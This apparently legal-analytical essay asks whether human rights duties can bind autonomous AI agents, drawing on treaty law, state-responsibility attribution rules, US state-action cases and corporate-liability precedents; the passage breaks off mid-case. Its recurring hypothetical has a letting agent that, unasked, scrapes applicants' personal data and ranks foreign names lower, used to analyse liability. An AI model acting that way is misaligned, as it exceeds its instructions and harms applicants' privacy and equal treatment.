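# Can human rights duties bind autonomous AI agents?

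## What is a human rights duty, and what is an AI agent?

Human rights duties are the obligations that correspond to human rights. If a person has a right to privacy, others have a duty not to interfere with it, and international treaties place most such duties on states. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software tools, with little human direction at each step. Companies now give these systems work that people used to do, such as answering sales enquiries or filling in forms on websites, and some of their actions would infringe someone's rights if a person took them. It is an open question whether human rights duties can bind the system itself or only the people and organisations behind it.

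### Rights as claims

Lawyers and philosophers mostly analyze rights with a scheme that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld devised in the early twentieth century. Its strictest kind of right is a claim. One person has a claim that another do something exactly when the other owes them a duty to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of an employee who has a claim to her pay, which means that her employer owes her a duty to pay it. She is the rights-holder, the person owed the duty, and her employer is the duty-bearer, the party that owes it.

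A claim needs at least one duty-bearer, and it can have many. A child's right against abuse puts a duty on everyone else. The duty is also directed, meaning that it is owed to the person who holds the claim. An employer who withholds wages has wronged the employee in particular, not merely behaved badly.

People also use "right" more loosely. A landlord's right to choose a tenant is largely what Hohfeld called a privilege, meaning only that the landlord has no duty to choose otherwise. An applicant's right not to lose a flat because of her surname is a claim, which limits that privilege.

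Most human rights are claims on a duty-bearer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights*, although some in the treaties are close to being goals that governments must work towards. So anyone who asserts a human right against an AI agent has to name a duty-bearer, and the treaties already assign that role to governments.

### Why the treaties name states

Article 17 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) provides that "No one shall be subjected to arbitrary or unlawful interference with his privacy". This gives everyone the right but does not specify who must refrain from interfering. Read alone, it could apply to a police force, a neighbour or a piece of software. Article 2 places the duty on each state that joins the Covenant, which "undertakes to respect and to ensure" the listed rights to all individuals within its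 territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The state must also pass whatever laws the rights require and ensure that victims have an effective remedy.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, wrote in *General Comment No. 31* (2004) that the Article 2 obligations bind states and have no direct horizontal effect in international law. This means that they do not apply directly between private parties. A tenant therefore cannot hold a private landlord to the Covenant itself, though national law may well give her a case.

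Human rights treaties focus on states partly because a treaty is in part a contract among the states that join it, as the Committee noted, and landlords and software companies do not sign treaties. The focus also has a historical reason. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, describes human rights law as law that states created primarily to regulate their own activity, and calls applying it to private actors a major challenge. These reasons explain whom the drafters had in mind, but they do not show that only a state can do the kind of harm that the rights guard against.

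The preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, is addressed more broadly, to "every individual and every organ of society", and calls on them to strive to promote respect for the rights the Declaration lists. A company is an organ of society on any ordinary reading, but an AI agent fits the description much less naturally. The Declaration is also not a treaty, and a general call to strive gives nobody a claim against anyone in particular. The Covenant's preamble has similar language, under which the individual has "duties to other individuals and to the community". The drafters kept this broad wording for the preambles and wrote the binding undertaking for states.

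Lawyers usually divide what states owe into three duties. FIDH's *Obligations of states under the main UN Human Rights Instruments*, a guide from an international federation of human rights groups, sets them out roughly as follows:

- Respect: the state must not itself interfere with people's exercise of their rights.
- Protect: the state must protect people against violations by others, including private actors.
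- Fulfil: the state must take steps that make it easier for everyone to exercise their rights.

The duty to protect is the one that concerns private companies and their software. It is a positive obligation, meaning that the state must act, not just refrain from interfering. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a state can violate the Covenant by failing to take appropriate measures to prevent, punish, investigate or redress harm by private parties. Even then, the state is the one that has broken the treaty. A University of Michigan history of human rights standards calls governments the "principal" duty-bearers, which leaves room for others without naming any.

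### What makes software an agent

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research and found that researchers use the term for systems that call a software tool, pursue a long task by themselves or change their behaviour over time. The leading AI companies also emphasise different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic focuses on control, defining agents as systems in which a language model directs its own process and decides how to use its tools.

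The difference matters when deciding who bears a duty. OpenAI's wording includes a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Under Anthropic's wording, the model chooses the steps, so a principal might disown the result because it did not choose them.

The definition at the top of this section combines both elements and is close to the one in *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents. *ASTELD* defines an autonomous agent as a system that keeps information between interactions, makes plans with several steps, calls outside tools to carry them out, and can act without a person approving each step. This excludes ordinary chatbots, which produce text and leave the acting to the reader, and traditional automation, which follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance.

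AI systems vary in how far they can act without human approval. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports four levels from a 2026 paper by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. From lowest to highest, the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. The OECD also uses the term "agentic AI" only for several co-ordinated agents that split up a task, according to its summary *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. Such a group has more steps at which something can go wrong, and often more companies behind it.

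None of these definitions implies that the software has a mind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, and the same caution applies to "act" and "decide". In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for a principal, and calling a program an "agent" does not give it that status.

### What agents do, and who stands behind them

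The Index is the most detailed public survey of agents on the market, though its data stop at the end of 2025. To be included, each of its 30 products had to make at least three tool calls in a row without help, work from a general goal, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. Thirteen were business platforms, twelve were chat applications with tools, and five worked mainly through a web browser. Developers advertised them for research, routine work in personnel, sales and customer support, and tasks such as filling in forms, ordering and booking. Many business agents start when an email arrives or a database changes, and then run without human involvement. *ASTELD*, from August 2026, places the agent OpenClaw at the fourth of five autonomy levels, where a system breaks a complex goal into steps and carries it out from start to finish.

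To do personal or commercial errands, an agent needs information about people. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that agents must open things such as files, emails and calendars, and warns that a malfunction or an attack can leak the contents into other applications. People who deal with an agent may not know that it is software. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 products. Six made their web traffic look like that of a human visitor.

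An agent has a developer, who builds the model or the agent itself, a deployer, which is the organisation that puts it into use, and a user, who gives it instructions. One company can fill more than one role, and several companies can share a role. Most products in the Index run on a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the company that sells an agent often did not build its model.

This division of labour also limits what each party knows. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses set up their own agents, as a case where the platform and the customer jointly make the final product and neither fully controls or sees the other's part. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. If such an agent treats someone badly, each party can truthfully point to something another party did.

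### The letting case

Suppose a letting company tells an AI agent to fill its flats. The company doesn't mention names or background checks, but the agent collects applicants' personal data from other websites and ranks people with foreign names lower. Of 100 applicants with foreign names, 12 are offered a viewing, compared with 30 of 100 other applicants. Applicants with foreign names are therefore two-fifths as likely to be offered a viewing. If names made no difference, a gap that wide would arise by chance well under 1% of the time.

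In a variant, a city housing office runs the same agent with the same instruction and gets the same result, but the deployer is now a public body. The UN Human Rights Committee says the acts of public authorities at every level, including local ones, can engage the state's responsibility under the Covenant.

The applicants are the rights-holders in both versions, and none of them chose the agent or agreed to its methods. The letting company or housing office is both the deployer and the agent's principal. The employee who typed the instruction is the user. The developer may be one firm or two, depending on whether the seller of the agent also built its model.

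The data collection in this case bears on privacy, which Article 17 of the Covenant protects. The ranking bears on equal treatment. Article 26 requires the law to protect everyone against discrimination on grounds such as race and national origin, and a foreign name is an obvious proxy for both.

The ranking may still be discriminatory even though nobody asked for it. The Covenant does not define discrimination, but in General Comment No. 18 the UN Human Rights Committee pointed to the UN convention on racial discrimination, whose definition covers distinctions with the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. The letting company may have had no such purpose, but the figures show that effect.

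Of the three, the right to housing applies least directly. It comes from a separate treaty, the United Nations' International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which requires each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards realising the rights progressively. This doesn't entitle any applicant to a particular flat, but it helps explain why excluding someone from viewings is more serious than excluding them from a shop's mailing list.

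### Three claims that sound alike

International statements on AI routinely call for respect for human rights. Just Security cites UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the OECD's AI principles and a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich countries. In the letting agent's case, "AI must respect human rights" could mean that the agent itself owes the applicants a duty, that someone behind it does, or that its makers should build it to behave as if it owed one.

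If the agent itself owed the duty, an applicant would have a claim against the software, separate from any claim against the company. The law would have to recognise the agent as capable of owing duties. Some scholars have proposed a "legal actor" status, under which an agent would owe duties without holding rights.

A duty on someone behind the agent requires nothing so new. When a lift injures a passenger, courts consider the duties of the building's owner, the maintenance firm and the manufacturer, not of the lift. The difficulty with AI agents is identifying the right party and connecting it to the agent's act. Shany thinks this is especially hard when many parties help develop a system that then operates unpredictably, and he warns that this could weaken the victim's right to an effective remedy.

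Making the agent behave as if it owed a duty is an engineering task, and testers can measure how well it works. Lift doors reopen when a sensor detects a hand, but the sensor gives the passenger no claim. Similarly, a developer could train the letting agent to ignore names and leave other websites alone. If the training failed for one applicant in fifty, she would still need to know whom she could sue and for what, even though it had worked for the other forty-nine.

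The answer may differ for each of the three, and one answer does not determine another. Because one right can have several duty-bearers, a duty on the agent would not by itself release the letting company. The agent could also owe nothing while the company owes a good deal and the developer has trained the agent to treat most applicants fairly.

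## When does an AI agent's act count as the act of a state?

Human rights law applies most easily to an AI agent's acts when a government is using the agent. If the agent's act is legally the state's act, the state's existing duties apply, and nobody has to decide whether software can owe duties of its own. Attribution is the legal term for treating an act as the act of a particular person, company or state.

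The standard rules for attributing conduct to states are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts and tribunals regularly rely on them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Intention matters only if the particular obligation requires it, according to the commentary in the United Nations edition. Otherwise, someone with a complaint about software need not show that it meant to do anything.

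### Organs of the state and their tools

Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, meaning the people and bodies that make up its organisation and act on its behalf. This applies to organs of any rank, and the Commission pointed to claims bodies after the Second World War that treated the acts of mayors and police officers as acts of the state. It also applies when an organ does something commercial, such as entering into a contract.

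An organ "includes any person or entity" to which national law gives that status. The Commission explained that "person or entity" means any natural or legal person, such as an office holder or a department. AI agents are not generally legal persons, so on this reading an agent is only a means by which an organ acts, like a clerk's spreadsheet. The same would be true even if a legislature named a piece of software as the decision-maker on parking fines, which might make the software look like an organ.

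A government office that runs an AI agent is still an organ of the state. When the office refuses an application, the refusal is an act of the state, whether a clerk or a program drew up the list of applications to refuse.

Article 5 extends attribution to bodies outside the state's organisation if the law empowers them to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's examples include airlines with immigration powers and private security firms that guard prisons. If a railway company has police powers, its use of those powers is attributable to the state but its ticket sales are not. Attribution applies even if the body uses its own discretion, and it does not require proof that the state controlled the body. A firm would probably qualify if a statute empowered it to decide benefit claims and it used an AI agent to decide them. It would not qualify when it used the agent to find new customers.

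Neither article settles whether an act is still the state's when an agent departs from its orders. Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ acting in its official capacity remains the state's even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". In the leading case, *Caire*, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used the means that came with it.

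Article 7 applies only to state organs and bodies with governmental authority. If an AI agent is neither, the article still covers the office that runs it. Suppose a benefits agency forbids its agent to look at claimants' nationality, and the agent looks anyway. The agency was still deciding claims in its official capacity, despite its internal instruction. In 1898 the Spanish government defended the rule on the practical ground that victims usually could not prove whether an official had acted on orders. Instructions to an AI agent may be easier to record, but victims would still depend on the government for the record.

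An exception covers conduct so far from an official's functions that it counts as private. This exception is hard to apply to software. A police officer who robs a shop on a day off acts as a private individual, but an AI agent has no private capacity. If a benefits agent stopped processing claims and started trading shares with the agency's money, the trades would be either the state's act or nobody's. The Commission's commentary helps somewhat when such conduct recurs, because the state can then be expected to notice and stop it.

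### Instruction, direction and control

Article 8 also attributes to a state the conduct of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that caused the harm.

In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice considered how much control a state must have over a group for the group's acts to count as the state's own. The United States had financed and supported the contras, a rebel force fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses in general, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. Heavy subsidies and heavy dependence were not enough. In *Tadić* in 1999, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia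 war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control". That test required the state to take part in planning and supervision as well as provide money and equipment. The International Law Commission noted that *Tadić* concerned a different legal question, and it left the degree of control to be judged case by case.

Under the stricter test, "effective control", a state is not responsible for everything an AI developer's agents do just because it funds the developer or is its largest customer. The state would have to control the operation in question. Unlike with a rebel force, whoever runs an agent's servers can usually stop it at any moment. It is unsettled whether this power amounts to effective control when the agent chooses its own steps.

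Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", which again does not naturally describe software. If a court treated an agent as such a person anyway, its victims might be worse off, because the state would gain an argument that it lacks when it uses its own tools. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. An unlawful act counts as the state's if it was incidental to the task, but not if it clearly went beyond it. If the state had effective control, the act counts as its own even if its instructions were ignored.

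Under Article 11, conduct can also become a state's act after the event, if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. Iran did this after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Verbal approval alone is not normally enough. Suppose activists use an AI agent to compile a list of suspected illegal immigrants from social media. The state would not adopt their conduct if a minister praised the list, but it would if a ministry declared the operation its own and kept it running. Article 11 does not specify who or what must have carried out the conduct, so it may be the easiest of these rules to apply to an AI agent.

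### Does a human have to have acted?

The closest study of these rules and AI is Boutin's (2022) *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. Boutin notes that some scholars find attribution straightforward because whatever a state's armed forces do in their official capacity is the state's act, with or without AI. She disagrees with this reasoning, arguing that the articles presuppose human conduct and that a state is responsible only if human conduct caused or contributed to the breach.

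AI can make it hard to find that conduct in the person at the controls. Someone who uses object recognition as a visual aid, and can also see the target, plainly acts. An air defence system in automatic mode gives its operator so little time and information that the power to abort an attack may be meaningless. With many systems in between, the operator formally approves each recommended target but cannot really assess it. Boutin looks to the earlier decisions of the commanders and officials who chose to deploy the system and set its limits. Those decisions are human conduct and attributable to the state, so she concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states.

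The state is responsible under both views in nearly every current case, but on Boutin's view a claimant has to trace the harm to a human decision. The simpler view fits the Commission's text rather better, since the commentary describes attribution as a normative operation that does not rest on factual causality alone. For a benefits agency or a housing office, it should be enough to show that the office made its decisions through the agent.

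Boutin also considers future systems so independent that no human decision explains what they do. One could then treat the AI itself as the state's agent under Article 8, and she suggests that Article 7 might cover acts that depart from its instructions. She is wary of this approach because it implies that an AI system has a kind of legal personality. Another obstacle is that the Commission confined Article 7 to organs and bodies with governmental authority, so it would not cover an agent whose acts are attributed to the state only under Article 8.

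Just Security argues that the actions of AI agents are "not directly attributable to a state" and that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms. The claim about attribution is right for most agents that private companies run, but too broad for agents that a public office uses to do its work. Where a state has a duty of care, foreseeability can determine whether it took enough care, but it does not determine whether an act was the state's.

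### Breach at the stage of development or purchase

A state can also break its obligations before an agent does anything, because developing or buying a system is itself an act of the state. Boutin argues that a state may already be in breach if it develops or acquires an AI system without ensuring that the system can comply with the state's obligations. A breach can occur without anyone being harmed, provided that the obligation applies at that stage.

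The argument has a firm basis for weapons because Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Human rights treaties contain no equivalent provision on software, so Boutin relies on the general duty to take active steps to secure rights. She infers that states must seek information from the seller and test the systems they buy. The seller's secrecy does not excuse a state from these duties. If a system cannot be made to comply, the state should stop developing it or give humans a larger part in its operation.

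This argument matters most to applicants who cannot prove what an agent did in their own case, because they could instead point out that the office never tested it for bias. But the duty is largely one of diligence. An office that tested carefully and still missed the fault may have met its duty at the time of purchase, and the claim would then have to rest on what the agent did in use.

### State action in the United States

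American courts deal with a similar problem under the US Constitution, whose rights mostly bind government and not private parties. A federal statute, known as Section 1983, lets people sue those who violate such rights "under color of" state law. Under the state action doctrine, this can include a private company. Courts have generally used three tests:

- Public function: the company performs a function that has traditionally and exclusively belonged to the state. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a private doctor under contract to treat prisoners met this test.
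- Compulsion: the state coerced the company into the act or significantly encouraged it.
- Joint participation: the company and the government were so entwined in the act that it was in effect a joint one.

Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, argued that vendors of government AI should sometimes count as state actors under these tests. They began with lawsuits over automated decisions. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the home care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. She and others had trouble finding out why. Claimants there and in Idaho won court orders against the state agencies, but the vendors were not defendants. The agencies had little part in designing the systems, so the orders did not apply to those who knew most about the design. The paper's abstract reports that governments often responded to such challenges by saying they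 could not be responsible for something they did not understand.

The argument depends on whether a company supplies the state with a tool or performs a function for it. A company that sells the state a hammer is not a state actor, but one whose system supplies the reasoning behind a benefits decision is more like the prison doctor, who exercised judgment on the state's behalf. Crawford and Schultz exclude general-purpose software, and even general-purpose AI, from their argument. This is a large exception for today's agents, because many of them run on a few general-purpose models. The firm that turns such a model into a benefits assessor might be a state actor, but the model's developer probably would not be.

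The public function test is difficult to meet, even for specialised vendors. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court stressed that few functions belong exclusively to the state, and listed administering insurance payments among those that do not. Joint participation looks more promising, and the case on which Crawford and Schultz chiefly relied rested mainly on it.

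That case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, arose from a Michigan system called MiDAS that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. People whose records it flagged had ten days to answer a questionnaire, which many never received, and failing to answer counted as fraud. The system made more than 22,000 fraud findings, of which 93% were wrong. In 2018 a federal trial court refused to dismiss the claims against the companies involved. One of them, SAS, said it was merely a contractor that had provided software, but the court noted that SAS also implemented and maintained the system under its contract. Another, CSG, allegedly had managerial authority over the project. A third, FAST, did not contest that it was a state actor.

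The ruling was preliminary and rested on the claimants' allegations rather than on proof. Later decisions did little to test it. State officials appealed, claiming immunity, and the appeals court let only the due process claims stand, according to a later opinion of the Eastern District of Michigan. The parties then agreed to drop the equal protection and search-and-seizure claims against all defendants. The heading of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) shows that FAST and CSG were still parties when the case returned to the appeals court.

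The same appeals court took a narrow view of compulsion in another 2023 case, in which employees of the food company Smucker's had sought religious exemptions from a vaccination requirement. An executive order required the company, as a federal contractor, to impose the rule. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a legal advocacy group, explains that the order left the company discretion over exemptions, so the government had not coerced it into refusing them. The chief judge wrote, "To be regulated does not make one a regulator." A vendor that decides how its agent will meet a government's specification could make much the same argument.

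*Cahoo* also concerned a simpler kind of system. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Michigan software used logic trees, in which a given answer, or no answer, led to a fixed result. People had chosen those rules in advance. If an agent devises its own method, its vendor can more plausibly say that it never designed the step that caused the harm. In a footnote, Crawford and Schultz raised the possibility that constitutional liability might one day have to apply to AI systems themselves, but noted that remedies would be a problem because a judge can't give orders to a robot as easily as to a person.

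### The city housing office

The housing office that runs the letting agent is an organ of the state under Article 4, even though it ranks low in the hierarchy and letting flats has a commercial side. The office used the agent to choose whom to invite, so the office's failure to invite an applicant is the state's act. If the employee had told the agent to ignore names and the agent had used them anyway, the failure would still be the state's act under Article 7.

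The applicants would still have to show a breach. The gap in viewings is strong evidence of a discriminatory effect, which can be enough under the Covenant. The office could try to show an objective and reasonable ground for the difference, but a preference for familiar surnames is not one. It would also have to justify collecting applicants' personal data from other websites, because that was also its own act.

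Attribution to the state is less certain if the city hires a letting company that runs the agent. Article 5 would apply if a statute gave the company the city's power to allocate public housing. If the company merely finds tenants under a contract, its work looks more like the railway's ticket sales, and the applicants would have to rely on Article 8. Because the city's instruction to fill the flats was lawful, they would have to argue that ranking people was part of that task and did not clearly go beyond it. This is a good argument, since the company has to choose between applicants somehow. Even so, the city is in a stronger position than if its own staff had run the agent.

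In the United States, the applicants could sue the city directly under the Constitution. They could also sue the letting company if it and the city had run the selection together. But the figures alone would not win an equal protection claim, because the Supreme Court has required proof of a discriminatory purpose since *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Such a purpose would be hard to prove when the only one anyone expressed was to fill the flats.

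### A private agent that no state directs

In the original letting case, the company is private and no public body gave the instruction, so none of the articles makes the ranking a state's act. The Commission described its list as "limitative", meaning that a state is not responsible for conduct outside the list unless it has specifically undertaken to be. A landlord's licence would not help the applicants, because Article 5 requires a specific grant of public authority, and general regulation of a business is not such a grant.

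The state may still have failed in its own duty to protect the applicants from private discrimination. The Commission gives the example of an embassy seized by private individuals. The host state is not responsible for their acts, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy. Even if the state failed in its duty to the applicants, the ranking remains a private act, so a human rights claim over it needs a rule that binds someone other than a state.

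## Has international law placed human rights duties on anyone but states?

International law binds parties other than states, though mostly for the gravest abuses. It has bound individuals since the 1940s at the latest, and both sides in civil wars since 1949. Each time, states or an international court had to accept that the new party had duties, and none has yet accepted this for software. How far international law binds companies is still disputed.

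### Individuals

When the Allies tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, defence lawyers argued that international law governed only sovereign states and could not be used to punish the people who acted for them. The International Military Tribunal rejected this argument in its 1946 judgment, writing that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities", and that punishing those men was the only way to enforce the law.

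The Nuremberg defendants had not consented to the charter under which they were tried. Four Allied powers had signed it in August 1945. It listed the crimes and made individuals answerable for them, and the judges added that states had long punished individual soldiers for breaking the laws of war. Under the charter, following orders was no defence. The judges said the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible".

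The Tribunal could also declare organisations criminal, and it did so with the SS, the Gestapo and the leadership corps of the Nazi Party. These declarations exposed members to prosecution but did not punish the organisations themselves.

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, gives the court jurisdiction only over "natural persons", meaning human beings, so an AI agent cannot be a defendant there. France had proposed adding companies, but the negotiators could not agree. Under Article 25, a person is liable for committing a crime alone, jointly or through someone else, and for ordering or helping with it. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge as well. A commander who deliberately used an AI agent to kill civilians could therefore be a defendant.

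The duties that international criminal law places on individuals cover only a small part of what human rights protect. The International Criminal Court tries genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. An employee who discriminates against tenants by ranking them by surname commits none of these crimes. Nuremberg established that states are not the only possible duty-bearers, but not that every human right binds everyone.

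### Armed groups

Article 3 of all four 1949 Geneva Conventions requires "each Party to the conflict" in a civil war, including rebels, to treat humanely anyone who takes no part in the fighting. In 2004 the appeals chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone called it well settled that the laws of war bind non-state parties to a conflict, even though only states can join the treaties.

A second protocol to the Conventions, from 1977, sets a higher threshold. It applies to a rebel group that has a responsible command and controls enough territory to keep up military operations "and to implement this Protocol", so a group has to be able to comply before the rules apply to it.

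Human rights duties on armed groups are more controversial than duties under the laws of war, partly because governments fear that such duties would make rebels look like a rival state. UN bodies have nevertheless accepted them in some cases. In 2013 the committee that monitors the UN convention on discrimination against women wrote that armed groups must respect human rights in certain circumstances, particularly if they have an identifiable political structure and significant control over territory and population. A UN commission of inquiry on Syria had said in 2012 that the most basic rules, such as the ban on torture, bind armed groups whatever the circumstances.

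Both statements are expert views rather than treaty law, but there is a strong practical reason for them. If rebels run a town's courts and prisons, a duty that only the government owes is of little use to the residents.

### Subjects of law that are not alike

A subject of international law is an entity that can hold rights or owe duties under it. The leading authority on who can be one is the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*. Assassins in Jerusalem had killed Folke Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat mediating for the UN. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could bring an international claim for the harm, as a state could.

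The court said that the UN could claim for injuries to its staff. The subjects of a legal system, it wrote, are "not necessarily identical in their nature or in the extent of their rights", and their nature depends on the needs of the community. The UN was therefore an international person, though it was not a state and did not have all the rights and duties of one. The court inferred the UN's rights and duties from its functions. Member states had given the UN tasks that it could not carry out without being able to make such claims.

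It follows that nobody can rule out an AI agent merely because it is unlike a state or a human being, or could not hold most of their rights. But the opinion gives less support to duties on agents than this suggests, because the court relied on the fact that some fifty states, most of those then in existence, had created the UN and meant it to act on the international plane. No comparable group of states has intended software to have such a role.

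### Clapham's case, and the reply from consent

The fullest argument for extending human rights duties beyond states is Andrew Clapham's book *Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Actors* (2006). Clapham argues from the victim's perspective that, if rights protect human dignity, a person tortured by a company's guards suffers the same wrong as one tortured by the police. He thinks lawyers waste effort on whether a company or a rebel group is a "subject" of international law, and should instead ask whether it has the capacity to bear the particular duty. The answer can differ from one duty to the next.

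He also answers several objections. One is that human rights would become trivial if they applied to every private quarrel. Another is that duties would give armed groups legitimacy. Part of the answer to this second objection is already in the Geneva Conventions, where Article 3 provides that its application does not affect the legal status of the parties.

The more serious legal objection is that only states have consented to the treaties, and a treaty ordinarily binds only its parties. John Ruggie, then the UN's special representative on business and human rights, reported in 2007 that the main human rights instruments did not seem to impose direct legal responsibilities on companies. His 2011 UN Guiding Principles accordingly set out a responsibility for companies to respect rights that is not legally binding.

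This objection is right about the present treaties, but it does not settle what international law could do. International law bound the Nuremberg defendants, who never consented to the charter, and it binds rebels, who do not sign the Geneva Conventions. It could do so because states had agreed to bind them or because a rule had grown out of states' general practice. The obstacle to binding an AI agent is therefore that no state has agreed to a rule that does so, rather than the agent's inability to consent.

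*Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law* (Shany, 2023) describes this dependence on states as a general feature of the field, in which human rights become law through political "acts of recognition", such as treaties and state practice. Shany also describes an emerging class of digital rights that would place obligations directly on internet platforms and other technology companies, because their conduct can affect people's rights online more than government regulation does. Even these obligations would bind the companies, not their products.

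### How far private duties should go

The American scholar John Knox accepts that private parties can have human rights duties, but would limit them. In *Horizontal Human Rights Law* (2008), he pointed out that human rights law already deals with private conduct, mostly through the state's duty to protect. Treaties usually leave the details to the state, though some specify what states must forbid. Much more rarely, international law places the duty directly on the private party, as it does with genocide, and an international court can enforce that duty in only a few cases.

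In 2003, a UN expert body proposed norms that would have placed a long list of duties directly on companies. States were unwilling to go that far, and in 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. According to Knox, the problem was that the list went beyond what states had accepted, since duties on private actors were not new.

Knox also distinguished people's duties regarding each other's rights from their duties to the state or society. He was wary of the second kind because governments can use them as an excuse to restrict rights. The same danger would arise with AI agents. For example, a law requiring every agent to report its user's political opinions to the police would impose a duty on agents but harm the people human rights law is meant to protect.

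Steven Ratner's *Corporations and Human Rights* (2001) proposes that a company's duties should depend on how close it is to the government, how close it is to the people affected, which right is at stake, and the wrongdoers' position in the company. In the letting case, the company has no tie to government, but it deals directly with the applicants. A private landlord can also infringe the rights to equal treatment and privacy on its own, unlike the right to a fair trial. Those considerations favour a duty on the company. The last factor is hard to apply here because Ratner assumes that the wrongdoer is a person in the firm's hierarchy. The employee who typed "fill the flats" did nothing wrong, and the agent that ranked the applicants is not on the staff.

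### The American company cases

For several decades, the main place to test whether international law bound companies was the United States. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear a foreigner's civil claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". In 1980 an appeals court allowed such a claim over torture abroad, and other claimants later brought cases against companies. The Supreme Court then narrowed the statute in stages:

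| Case | What the claimants alleged | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) | Oil companies helped Nigerian forces to attack villagers | The statute does not cover violations that took place outside the United States |
| *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018) | A Jordanian bank helped to finance terrorist attacks | Claimants cannot sue foreign companies under the statute |
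| *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021) | Chocolate companies aided child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast | General corporate activity in the United States is not enough to bring a case within the statute |

None of these rulings held that a company cannot violate international law. The Court based *Jesner* largely on the risk of friction with foreign governments. In *Nestlé*, five of the nine justices said in separate opinions that American companies had no special immunity under the statute.

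The last of these cases to reach the court is the closest to AI agents. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has suppressed, sued the American technology firm Cisco. They alleged that it had developed surveillance technology that the government used to identify and catch them, and had thereby aided abuses including torture and forced labour. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), decided on 23 June, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that courts may not create new kinds of claim under the statute. The majority reasoned that creating them is a job for Congress and that lawsuits over international norms are bound to interfere with foreign policy. It left intact only claims for three eighteenth-century wrongs: piracy, violations of safe conduct, and offences against ambassadors.

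The claimants also sued under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue anyone who "subjects" a person to torture under the authority of a foreign state. The court held that the act does not cover those who merely assist. *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had overruled the court's 2004 precedent without admitting it. The post predicts that future human rights cases in American courts will rely on specific statutes, such as those on torture and trafficking, or on foreign law.

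*Cisco* does not change companies' duties under international law. The U.S. Supreme Court decided who may create a right to sue, not whether aiding torture violates international law. But a duty does little for victims if no court can hear their claim. Lawyers for people harmed by an AI agent abroad would face the same difficulty, whether they blamed the agent, its developer or its deployer. The torture statute would not help them against the software or the company, because it allows suits only against an "individual", which the court limited to human beings in 2012.

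### Nevsun and Urbaser

The Supreme Court of Canada has been more receptive. In *Nevsun Resources v. Araya* (2020), Eritrean workers said their country's military conscription system had forced them to work at a gold and copper mine partly owned by Nevsun, a Canadian company. They alleged slavery, forced labour and crimes against humanity, and based the claim on customary international law, the unwritten rules that come from states' general practice. Nevsun asked the courts to strike out the claim, arguing that such law does not bind companies.

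The judges voted five to four to let the claim go ahead. Customary international law is part of Canadian common law unless it conflicts with legislation, and the majority thought it was not "plain and obvious" that companies were exempt from it. That test stops only claims that are certain to fail. The parties settled later that year, so no Canadian court decided whether Nevsun had broken international law.

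In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), an investment tribunal came closer to naming a human rights duty on a company. Urbaser, a Spanish shareholder in a water company serving greater Buenos Aires, claimed that Argentina had treated its investment unfairly. Argentina counterclaimed that the failure to invest enough in pipes and treatment works had violated residents' human right to water.

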